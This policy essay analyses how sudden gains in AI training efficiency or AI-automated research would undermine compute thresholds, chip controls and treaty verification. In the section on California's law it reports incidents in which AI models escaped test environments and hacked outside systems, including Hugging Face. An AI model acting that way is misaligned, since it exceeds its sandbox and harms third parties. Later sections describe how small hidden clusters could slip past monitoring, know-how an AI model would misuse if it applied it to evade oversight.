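Developers would first have to notice the method, and small experiments might not reveal it. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the imaginary design looks no better than the old one. Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that developers took until 2022 to correct their balance of model size and data for similar reasons. The mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and finding it took many expensive runs.

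Developers now routinely test a method by training models of several sizes and comparing how fast performance improves with size, so a careful laboratory would probably see a large gain coming some months before its main run. Outsiders would not get this warning. Methods that produce such gains also seem to be rare, since Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the progress between 2012 and 2023 to just two.

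### Many small gains in one release

A developer can also produce a jump by saving up ordinary improvements. Dario Amodei, whom Byrnes quotes, wrote in 2025 that AI companies regularly find improvements worth about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. Five of the smallest kind and two of the middle kind would multiply to

1.2⁵ × 2² ≈ 10

The real product would be smaller if the improvements overlapped, as the transformer features that Gundlach and colleagues tested did.

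Developers have good reason to combine improvements, because a frontier training run costs too much to repeat for every 20% gain. If efficiency rises 2.8-fold a year and a company goes two years without a successful large run, its next one could use methods almost eight times as efficient. gw's account of Spud describes such a case.

A developer that saves up gains for a new model falls behind the long-run trend and then catches up, but the trend itself doesn't change. A regulator who allowed for steady progress would have set the threshold low enough by the time the model appeared, but one who judged progress from the developer's recent releases would have set it too high.

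Limits on AI development could also lead to a sudden gain. Pachocki proposes that companies stop at agreed levels of loss until their safety work catches up. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. When the limit was relaxed, they could use all those improvements at once.

### AI that does the research

Automated research differs from the other possibilities because it could raise the rate of discovery and keep it high. How much depends on the share of the work that AI can take over. If AI does a share s of the work f times faster than people, research as a whole speeds up by

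1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s/f]

If AI does its share of the research 100 times faster than people, automating half of the work only doubles the overall speed. Automating 90% makes research nine times faster, and automating 99% makes it 50 times faster. AI could therefore improve steadily for years with little visible effect on research, then speed it up sharply as it took over the last few tasks.

#### The evidence from Anthropic

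The most detailed public study of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

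Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if they were improving 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that training compute had not begun growing faster.

If progress doubles while compute grows no faster, methods must be improving more than twice as fast as before. Suppose that scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, as in the capability formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and that compute and better methods once contributed one unit of progress a year each. Doubling takes progress from two units a year to four, and compute still supplies one, so better methods must supply three. Under the same assumptions, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies that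 methods were improving between 1.6 and 5 times as fast as before.

If training efficiency improved three times as fast as the old rate, which halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every 8 months, a tenfold reduction would take about nine months instead of 27. But "better methods" in this calculation covers everything except the amount of compute, including better data and reinforcement learning aimed at particular tests. Some of these improvements would do little to reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous skill.

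The underlying estimate is also fragile. METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 times by varying its analysis, and 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress among the material METR saw but could not describe, and a regulator would need those estimates most to set a compute threshold.

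Reinforcement learning is a competing explanation. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace once. OpenAI did so in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research, and Anthropic did so in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so, Anthropic's doubling was a delayed version of OpenAI's, and AI assistance won't necessarily produce another.

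dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests a mixture. Anthropic's scores fit a one-time jump when it introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. METR's data count against a jump with no acceleration after it, but they fit this combined version quite well.

#### Which research AI can already do

AI's effect on research is easiest to see in coding. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual researcher can do. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

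In tests in mid-2026, AI agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also improved a version of the NanoGPT speedrun program that people had already tuned heavily. The agents were better value than human contestants only for the first few thousand dollars of spending. After that, they produced few useful ideas. Stronger models have since appeared.

Work on training data may be easier to automate. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of public methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times more efficient, or about 1.9 times more efficient each year.

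The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, noted that many of these data improvements are the kind automated researchers could find by testing one dataset after another. Such tests need little computing power at small scale and give a clear score. Patel and Han caution that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can also learn from poorer text. They add that better designs probably helped mainly by making very large training runs possible.

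#### Could the gains feed on themselves?

Suppose AI did all the research on a fixed number of chips, and each doubling of efficiency doubled the research those chips could do. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency would then take 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the previous one.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
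|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months | 64 months |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 5.7 months | 4 months | 2.8 months |

Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1, until it nears another limit such as the minimum computation that training needs, but slows if r is below 1, even with AI doing all the research. Nobody has measured r well for frontier training, and today's AI does far less than all of the research. Lorica reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Pachocki can see unpublished results but also has an interest in the company's prospects.

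### A new kind of learning

Byrnes expects a different kind of AI, one that learns more like a brain, to eventually replace language models. In the pair of essays *Foom and Doom* (2025), Byrnes argues that this change could be very sudden. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives part of the reasoning.

Byrnes thinks that once people adopt an approach to machine learning, they quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. Apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction to the balance of model size and data, Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have made language models less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. Engineers have also made the software run faster on given hardware, but those savings are limited because a chip can't run faster than its top speed.

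Large savings would then have to come from a new approach, and its developers would need only a short time to refine it. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to differ from language models in two ways that would shorten that time further. It wouldn't get its abilities from a large stock of human writing, so nobody would have to assemble one. It would also need very little compute to train, so researchers could test ideas much faster.

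The size of the speedup depends on the brain's computing speed, which is uncertain. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, twenty years of brain activity comes to 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. 100 H100 chips could perform that in less than two days, so a small company could try well over a hundred versions in a year. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, each attempt would take the same chips six months.

Such a system might also attract little attention until it worked well. Language models were useful long before they could match experts, partly because they started with skills learned from human writing. A system that had to learn everything from its own experience might seem to have little practical use for most of its development.

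The history of image recognition counts against the first step of the argument, because the compute needed to match AlexNet kept falling for seven years as researchers improved one design after another. Byrnes acknowledges not having checked that case and calls the history of language models weak evidence for either side. The argument is stronger when it uses brains as evidence that a more efficient way of learning may exist. But researchers don't know how to build a system that learns that way, so forecasts of when one will arrive, or how quickly they would refine it, are mostly guesswork.

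### The case for gradual change

Most of the measured gains in efficiency accumulated from many causes. Karpathy's reconstruction of GPT-2 costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for the original in 2019. Byrnes offers a rough breakdown of this 600-fold saving:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (faster software) × 8 (better data) = 600

Each factor is smaller than ten, and together they took seven years to accumulate. Likewise, the average record in the NanoGPT speedrun cut training time by only about 4%.

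Experiments also need chips, however quickly AI produces ideas. A laboratory that sets aside 10²⁶ FLOP for research can run 10,000 trials at 10²² FLOP or 100 trials at 10²⁴. If an improvement appears only in the larger trials, even a million automated researchers can't test more than 100 ideas. They could choose ideas more carefully and stop bad trials early, and each gain in efficiency would let them run slightly more trials on the same budget. But the limit applies most strongly to scale-dependent methods, which could produce the largest jumps.

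In October 2026, Google DeepMind provided direct evidence for gradual progress. It reported no significant speed-up in its own AI development, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment.

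That evidence became less clear within weeks. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview reported by The News International on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. An index of finished models would reflect such help only after a delay, because a better method can't raise a score until a model has been fully trained with it.

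The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives more weight to the signs of acceleration. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. The update's unanimous forecast is that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This forecast extends a trend of about a year at one company to work that AI has not yet done alone, and is not a second measurement.

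It is still a serious possibility for lawmakers to plan for. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress had passed the act at the start of December 2026, those measures would start in mid-2028, by which time these forecasters expect AI to already be doing the research itself.

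## What would a sudden gain do to compute thresholds?

If training suddenly became ten times more efficient, developing a capability that now takes slightly more compute than the American threshold would no longer trigger the American laws. After a hundredfold gain, it would no longer trigger the European law either. The largest developers would mostly stay covered, because they would use the gain to build stronger models, but smaller ones could match today's best models without crossing any threshold. Something similar has already begun without a sudden gain. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

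### A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help, takes slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. The table shows what would happen after gains of different sizes. The costs are based on Heim and Koessler's rental price. The last two columns show how long ordinary progress would take to produce the same gain, first if the compute needed halves every 8 months and then if it falls tenfold a year.

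| Gain | Training compute needed | Computing bill | Threshold laws that still apply | Time at the 8-month halving | Time at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | $70 million | EU, California, New York, Illinois | – | – |
| 10× | 10²⁵ FLOP | $7 million | EU | 27 months | 12 months |
| 100× | 10²⁴ FLOP | $700,000 | None | 53 months | 24 months |
| 1,000× | 10²³ FLOP | $70,000 | None | 80 months | 36 months |

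In the 10× row, a further saving of a few percent would bring the model below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Even after a 1,000-fold gain, the model would be large enough for the EU to presume that it is general-purpose. Its developer would have to supply technical documentation but wouldn't have to test the model for dangerous capabilities.

The European Commission needs about nine months to amend its threshold, so it could keep up with ordinary progress but not with a sudden gain. Congress would struggle even with ordinary progress. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act. If it took three years to pass a law, ordinary progress at the faster pace would reach the table's last row in that time.

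A regulator could prepare by setting the threshold low in advance:

threshold = C ÷ (g × a)

Here C is the compute the capability needs today, g is the sudden gain the regulator wants to allow for, and a is the ordinary fall in the requirement during the time it takes to amend the rule. For a tenfold sudden gain and a nine-month amendment at the faster pace, a is 5.6 and the threshold should be

10²⁶ ÷ (10 × 5.6) ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

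That is less than a fifth of the European figure. A training run of that size costs about $1.3 million, which many ordinary companies can afford. Allowing for a hundredfold gain would lower the threshold to a run costing about $130,000. This safety margin would therefore require supervising many developers whose models, with today's methods, are nowhere near dangerous.

### Frontier models already below the American threshold

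On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish posted that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the company uses to train Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expected progress to speed up as AI took over more of the research, even if training runs grew little.

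McCandlish later clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). The American laws also count reinforcement learning, so the figures are comparable with the legal threshold.

McCandlish did not name the models or give their totals. Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models having used more. Nesov guessed that several versions of Opus, a smaller model, were below 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, Nesov's earlier estimate of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for those versions was at least three times too high. Nesov had based that estimate on the likely hardware and Anthropic's prices, much as a regulator without access to the company's records might have to.

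The disclosure is not evidence of a sudden gain. In the 22 months after Grok-3 became the first model known to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, ordinary progress would have cut the compute needed to match it about sevenfold at the slower pace and nearly seventyfold at the faster one. Either reduction is enough to bring models better than Grok-3 below the American threshold, so the threshold would probably have become outdated even without a dramatic discovery.

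Anthropic may well still count as a frontier developer in California, since one model above the threshold is enough to qualify. But SB 53 requires transparency reports only for models above the threshold, so Anthropic's reports on most of its 2026 releases appear to have been voluntary. The European threshold probably still covers many of those releases. McCandlish expects a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to bring more Claude models under regulation, which implies that at least some used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

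#### California's response

California's law, SB 53, also did not cover a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet the law's "reporting threshold". That phrase could refer to the compute threshold or to the kind of harm that an incident must involve. According to IT之家, McCandlish blames the compute threshold. If McCandlish is right, models that used too little compute to qualify as frontier models still broke out of a test and attacked another company.

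OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed, Constantin reported in August (*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

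The resulting review appeared on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents it as a response to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. The review recommends broader incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's training and use, state power to order an emergency shutdown, and baseline standards for all AI companies. If "all" includes developers below 10²⁶ FLOP, a sudden gain could no longer take a developer outside the law entirely.

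The legislature still has to act on these recommendations. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, about 16 months after OpenAI's request. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall fourfold at the slower pace and more than twentyfold at the faster one. The legislature can make a bill take effect at once, but only with a two-thirds majority. California has reacted quickly by the standards of lawmaking, but it may still be too slow to keep up with ordinary progress.

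### Leaders and followers

A sudden gain would help followers through the access effect and leaders through the performance effect. The table shows both effects after a hundredfold gain, for developers whose budgets stay the same.

| Computing budget | Training compute | Equivalent with today's methods | Threshold laws that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 million | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP | EU and American states |
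| $7 million | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | EU |
| $700,000 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | None |

(As in the first example, each run is slightly larger than the round number.)

The developer in the top row has the most powerful model, with capabilities nobody has tested before, and every threshold law covers it. No threshold law covers the developer in the bottom row, although it can reproduce the dangerous capability from the first example. A compute threshold would therefore still direct attention to where new dangers are most likely to appear first, but would do little to stop known dangers from spreading.

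The middle row is also a problem, because a developer with $7 million could build a model well beyond today's frontier without any duties under the American threshold laws. The laws would then not cover some new capabilities, in addition to cheap copies of old ones.

Governments can use the time between the largest developers gaining a capability and smaller developers catching up. If the largest developers find that their models can break into hospital networks, hospitals can repair their systems before smaller developers catch up, perhaps with help from the same models. This delay is fairly predictable under ordinary progress. If someone published a method that gave a hundredfold efficiency gain, smaller developers could begin training immediately, and hospitals might have only a few months. If the leading developer kept the method secret, hospitals would have until somebody leaked or rediscovered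 it.

A gain that grows with scale would favour the leaders more. With the hypothetical successor to the transformer discussed earlier, a developer training at 10²⁶ FLOP would gain a factor of about 500 in efficiency, while one training at 10²² FLOP would gain only about 15. A small laboratory would improve but fall further behind. But anyone with about 10²⁴ FLOP could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model, so this kind of gain would offer little protection against any but the poorest followers.

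Anthropic's disclosure gives some reason to doubt that a threshold will keep covering the leading companies. A company can use some efficiency gains to make a smaller model that costs less to run, rather than a more powerful one, which is attractive when millions of people use it. A leading company that does this may have a model below the threshold that outperforms all earlier models on some tasks, while it trains a larger one above the threshold.

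### Capability that the count misses

The examples so far assume that a model's training compute is a fair measure of what it can do. Reinforcement learning, inference and distillation are common practices that make training compute a less reliable measure, and they would also add to the effect of a sudden gain.

American and European laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but they count each FLOP the same as in pretraining. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and another 8 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning. The total, 8.8 × 10²⁵, is below the American threshold. By the estimate cited earlier, turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model can be worth as much as ten times more pretraining, so on tasks that benefit from reasoning, this model could perform like one pretrained with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Replacing the compute threshold with a limit on pretraining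 loss wouldn't solve this problem because, as Kaplan notes, that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

If one company further trains another's model, it is also possible that neither is responsible for the added training. Under the EU's rules, the second company takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It could therefore spend several million dollars on reinforcement learning without taking on those duties, even though the original model is already above the EU's threshold.

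The thresholds ignore inference compute after release. For a task that only has to succeed once, extra attempts can make up for a weaker model. If each attempt succeeds 0.5% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

With 100 billion active parameters and a million tokens per attempt, those 1,000 attempts take 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At the rental price used for training, this costs about $140, though it might cost several times more because chips are less efficient when generating text. The method works only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded and can tolerate the failures. Someone trying to break into a computer can see when an attempt has worked, though the failed attempts may alert the computer's owner. Someone trying to make a pathogen would have to do laboratory work to check each result.

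Distillation moves much of the computation to another model. Suppose a developer uses a large model with 400 billion active parameters, trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, to write a trillion tokens of training text for a smaller model with 20 billion active parameters.

| Computation | FLOP | Counted for the smaller model in the EU | Counted under the American state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the large model | 10²⁶ | No | No |
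| Writing the training text | 8 × 10²³ | Yes | No |
| Training the small model | 1.2 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes |
| Total for the small model | – | 9.2 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²³ |

The European count is almost eight times the American one, but both are far below their thresholds. The small model won't match the large one in everything, though it may learn a particular skill well if the text concentrates on it. Distillation may help explain Anthropic's figures. In the thread about the disclosure, Nesov speculates that one Opus model learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, the compute for Mythos contributed to a model whose own total was below 10²⁶ FLOP.

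A follower can use distillation only if a stronger model exists and its developer lets others use it, or fails to stop them. Rules on leading developers can therefore affect followers indirectly, for example by requiring the leaders to watch for customers who collect outputs in bulk. Followers can use an improved training method without access to a stronger model.

Each of these practices could multiply the effect of a sudden gain. If better methods reduced the training compute needed for a capability from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and running the model longer cut it another tenfold, the developer would need only 10²⁴ FLOP. A regulator who had prepared for a tenfold gain would have to deal with a hundredfold one. The combined reduction could be smaller than the product of the separate reductions, because a distilled model, for example, may already have most of the benefit of its teacher's reinforcement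 learning.

### Hooker's criticism

Sara Hooker, then head of the research division of the AI company Cohere, argued much of this in a 2024 essay that called compute thresholds short-sighted. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises the essay for policymakers. It argues that thresholds work well in fields such as medicine and aviation because what they measure is clearly connected to the harm. A baby's low birth weight, for example, is direct evidence of medical risk. Training compute is connected to harm only through capability, which developers can also raise with better data, fine-tuning, access to tools or a new architecture. The risk from a given capability also depends on the model's training data and how people use the model.

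Cohere's evidence includes several small models that outperformed much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for instance, beat Falcon 180B, which has about 22 times as many parameters. The gap in training compute is smaller, because Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. The formula from the first section gives 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Llama used about a fifth as much compute, which is still a substantial gain for models released less than a year apart.

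The criticism is strongest for models away from the frontier, where compute predicts test scores poorly. Mertens and colleagues found a closer relationship at the frontier. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that this relationship may have weakened since 2025, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell by how much without figures for individual models.

Cohere also warned that developers might adjust their models to stay below a threshold without making them safer. A sudden gain would make this much easier. Before the gain, a developer that stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP would have to accept a weaker model than its competitors had. Afterwards, it could avoid the rules and still build a model better than any that existed before the gain, although a competitor willing to cross the threshold could build an even better one.

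Some of the primer's other complaints have held up less well. It said in July 2024 that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, but Llama 3.1 405B exceeded the European one that same month. Cohere also had a commercial interest in how regulators judged model size, because it sold smaller models than the leading laboratories did.

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use a threshold only as a first filter, update it, and combine it with other tests. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold then has to do some paperwork and testing. Biden's executive order used a simple combined test, setting a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

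The two positions overlap more than they seem to, because Cohere also recommends thresholds that change over time and additional ways to choose which models to examine. They disagree mainly about whether governments will make those changes, and a sudden gain makes Heim and Koessler's answer harder to defend. If the filter includes a safe model by mistake, later tests can correct the error, but nobody has to test a dangerous model that the filter misses, so that error may go unnoticed until the model causes harm. A sudden gain would increase the number of dangerous models missed while the old threshold was still in force.

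The European Commission can designate models below its threshold, which is a partial remedy, but it would first have to know that such a model existed and have reason for concern. That is likely for a popular product from a large company and much less likely for a model that a small group trained privately for $700,000.

### The dispute over 10²⁵ FLOP

The first serious attempt to lower the American threshold shows how hard it can be to update one. According to McCandlish, Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53. In June 2026, the company proposed 10²⁵ for large developers, as part of a framework that would also let the government block dangerous models (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*).

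McCandlish said that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes its training is more efficient. Under a fixed FLOP threshold, efficient developers can build more capable models before the law covers them. If two companies build equally capable models, one with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the other with 9 × 10²⁵, the American laws cover only the first company, even though the second could build a stronger model with the same chips. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover both.

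In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic official described the bill as a translation of the June framework into legal language (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

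Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, arguing that complying with the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost small firms and independent developers proportionally more than wealthy laboratories, which could strengthen the leading companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

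McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakened the first part of that argument. The largest models may well take about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, but if models that advance the frontier can take less than 10²⁶, some of them use less than ten times a threshold of 10²⁵. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, ordinary progress would allow equally capable models to be trained below that threshold within 12 months.

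The word "eventually" is easier to defend. If performance per dollar kept improving at 49% a year, the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run would fall from $7 million to about $1 million in five years, and many more companies could afford one. Better algorithms would make a start-up less likely to cross the threshold if it wanted only a fixed level of capability, because it would need fewer FLOP each year. Crossing would be more likely for a start-up trying to keep up with the frontier.

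Whether the rules would apply to such a start-up depends on how the bill combines its tests. 新浪科技's *Anthropic 万字长文* (2026), a Chinese article on the June proposal, lists 10²⁵ FLOP, $500 million in AI revenue and $1 billion in research spending as alternatives. If meeting any one were enough, a small company that crossed the compute threshold would be covered, and Sacks would have a point. But McCandlish described the proposal as applying to large developers' models, which suggests a company would also have to meet a size test. In that case, most start-ups would be exempt however much compute they used.

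Safety advocates objected to the draft for other reasons. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it already is to stop the release of a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is ten times higher than the draft's, so a lower threshold does not by itself make a law stronger. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

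A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP combined with a size test would bring the large laboratories' more efficient models back under the rules, at least until the compute they needed fell another tenfold. But it wouldn't cover followers, because the size test would exempt the small developers who benefit most from the access effect. Removing the size test would cover more of them, though it would have the drawback Sacks describes. After a hundredfold gain, even that wouldn't be enough, because a follower could reach today's frontier with 10²⁴ FLOP.

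## What would a sudden gain do to control over chips?

Chip control would remain more effective than a compute threshold after a sudden gain, because even an efficient training run needs chips. A model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train would still need thousands of AI chips after a tenfold gain and hundreds after a hundredfold one. After a thousandfold gain it would need about 29, which would fit in one room, and inspectors would have little chance of finding them.

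### From operations to chips

The number of chips a run needs is its training compute divided by what one chip can do in the time available. An H100 at about 40% of its top speed performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days:

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP per chip) ≈ 29,000 chips

The table applies this to the dangerous capability from the previous section, using the earlier figures of $30,000 and 1,400 watts per chip. The last column shows how long the same run would take on only 16 chips.

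| Gain | Training compute | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Price of the chips | Power | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | $870 million | 41 MW | 495 years |
| 10× | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | $87 million | 4.1 MW | 50 years |
| 100× | 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | $8.7 million | 410 kW | 5 years |
| 1,000× | 10²³ FLOP | 29 | $870,000 | 41 kW | 6 months |

After a tenfold gain, the cluster would still use as much electricity as a few thousand homes, and the chip order would be large enough for a seller to remember. After a thousandfold gain, the chips would fit in four ordinary servers. The strictest treaty proposal would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and a cluster of that size could then finish the run in about six months.

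That proposal does include a generous safety margin. Suppose a government wants any unmonitored cluster to need at least five years (1.6 × 10⁸ seconds) to train the dangerous model. Then

largest unmonitored cluster = training compute ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 1.6 × 10⁸ s)

With today's methods, the limit is about 1,600 chips. It falls to 160 after a tenfold gain, 16 after a hundredfold gain and fewer than two after a thousandfold gain. A limit of 16 chips therefore accounts for a hundredfold gain. If the gain were larger, the government would have to track almost every H100 in the world, including those in universities and small companies.

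Lowering the cluster limit also takes longer than lowering a compute threshold. A new threshold applies to every developer as soon as it takes effect, but a new cluster limit does little until inspectors find the clusters it covers. Many of those clusters would contain chips that their owners bought years earlier, when nobody had to record where they went. Distributed training, in which computers at several sites train one model together, would make small clusters more useful and the search even harder.

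Large states can already hide enough chips for a big run. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's computing power, and would be enough for 23 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once if the owners gathered the chips into suitable clusters. A sudden gain would therefore do less to help China train such a model in secret than to help a small company or a criminal group do so.

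### Watching the chips that governments can find

Better methods would also make it harder to monitor known data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that governments first locate AI chips, then set aside sites too small for a large training run, and finally check what the remaining sites are doing. In one check, called compute accounting, a data centre keeps a record of its work and inspectors verify parts of it, for example by repeating some of the computations. The owner then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

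A data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 29 days, so to rule out such a run over a year, its owner would have to account for all but 8% of its chip-hours. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, an equivalent run would take 2.9 days, and less than 1% could remain unexplained. After a thousandfold gain, it would take 42 minutes. Inspectors would then need almost perfect records, because a prohibited run could fit within an ordinary maintenance period.

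Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how fast data can move in and out of each group of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast internal connections but only a slow link to the outside. It could still answer users' questions, because text contains little data, but it couldn't efficiently join other groups to train a large model. This works only if one group is too weak to train the model alone. At present, 128 H100s would need 62 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. After a tenfold efficiency gain, they could get the same result in about six years, and after a hundredfold gain, in about seven and a half months. Smaller groups would help, but each must still be large enough to hold the models that customers want to run.

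### Changes that governments couldn't undo

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what could leave governments unable to restrain AI development even if they wanted to. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt. The paper assumes a system based on the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues. States would ban large training runs, monitor chips, restrict research that made the compute threshold less effective, and check one another's compliance.

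Barnett lists 15 developments that could make this system fail and judges how hard each would be to reverse. Political resistance to inspections is reversible, because leaders can change their minds. Losing track of existing chips is difficult to reverse, though inspectors could find some of them with enough political support. Continued algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, because a government can't take back a method that thousands of people have read about and copied.

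The developments also make one another worse. A thousand hidden chips running a method ten times more efficient can do the work of 10,000 running the old one. If a government lets chips spread now because nobody can do much with a few hundred of them, it risks researchers later finding a way to do much more with the same chips. Barnett notes that nobody knows how much spread would be too much, and recommends acting before there is clear evidence.

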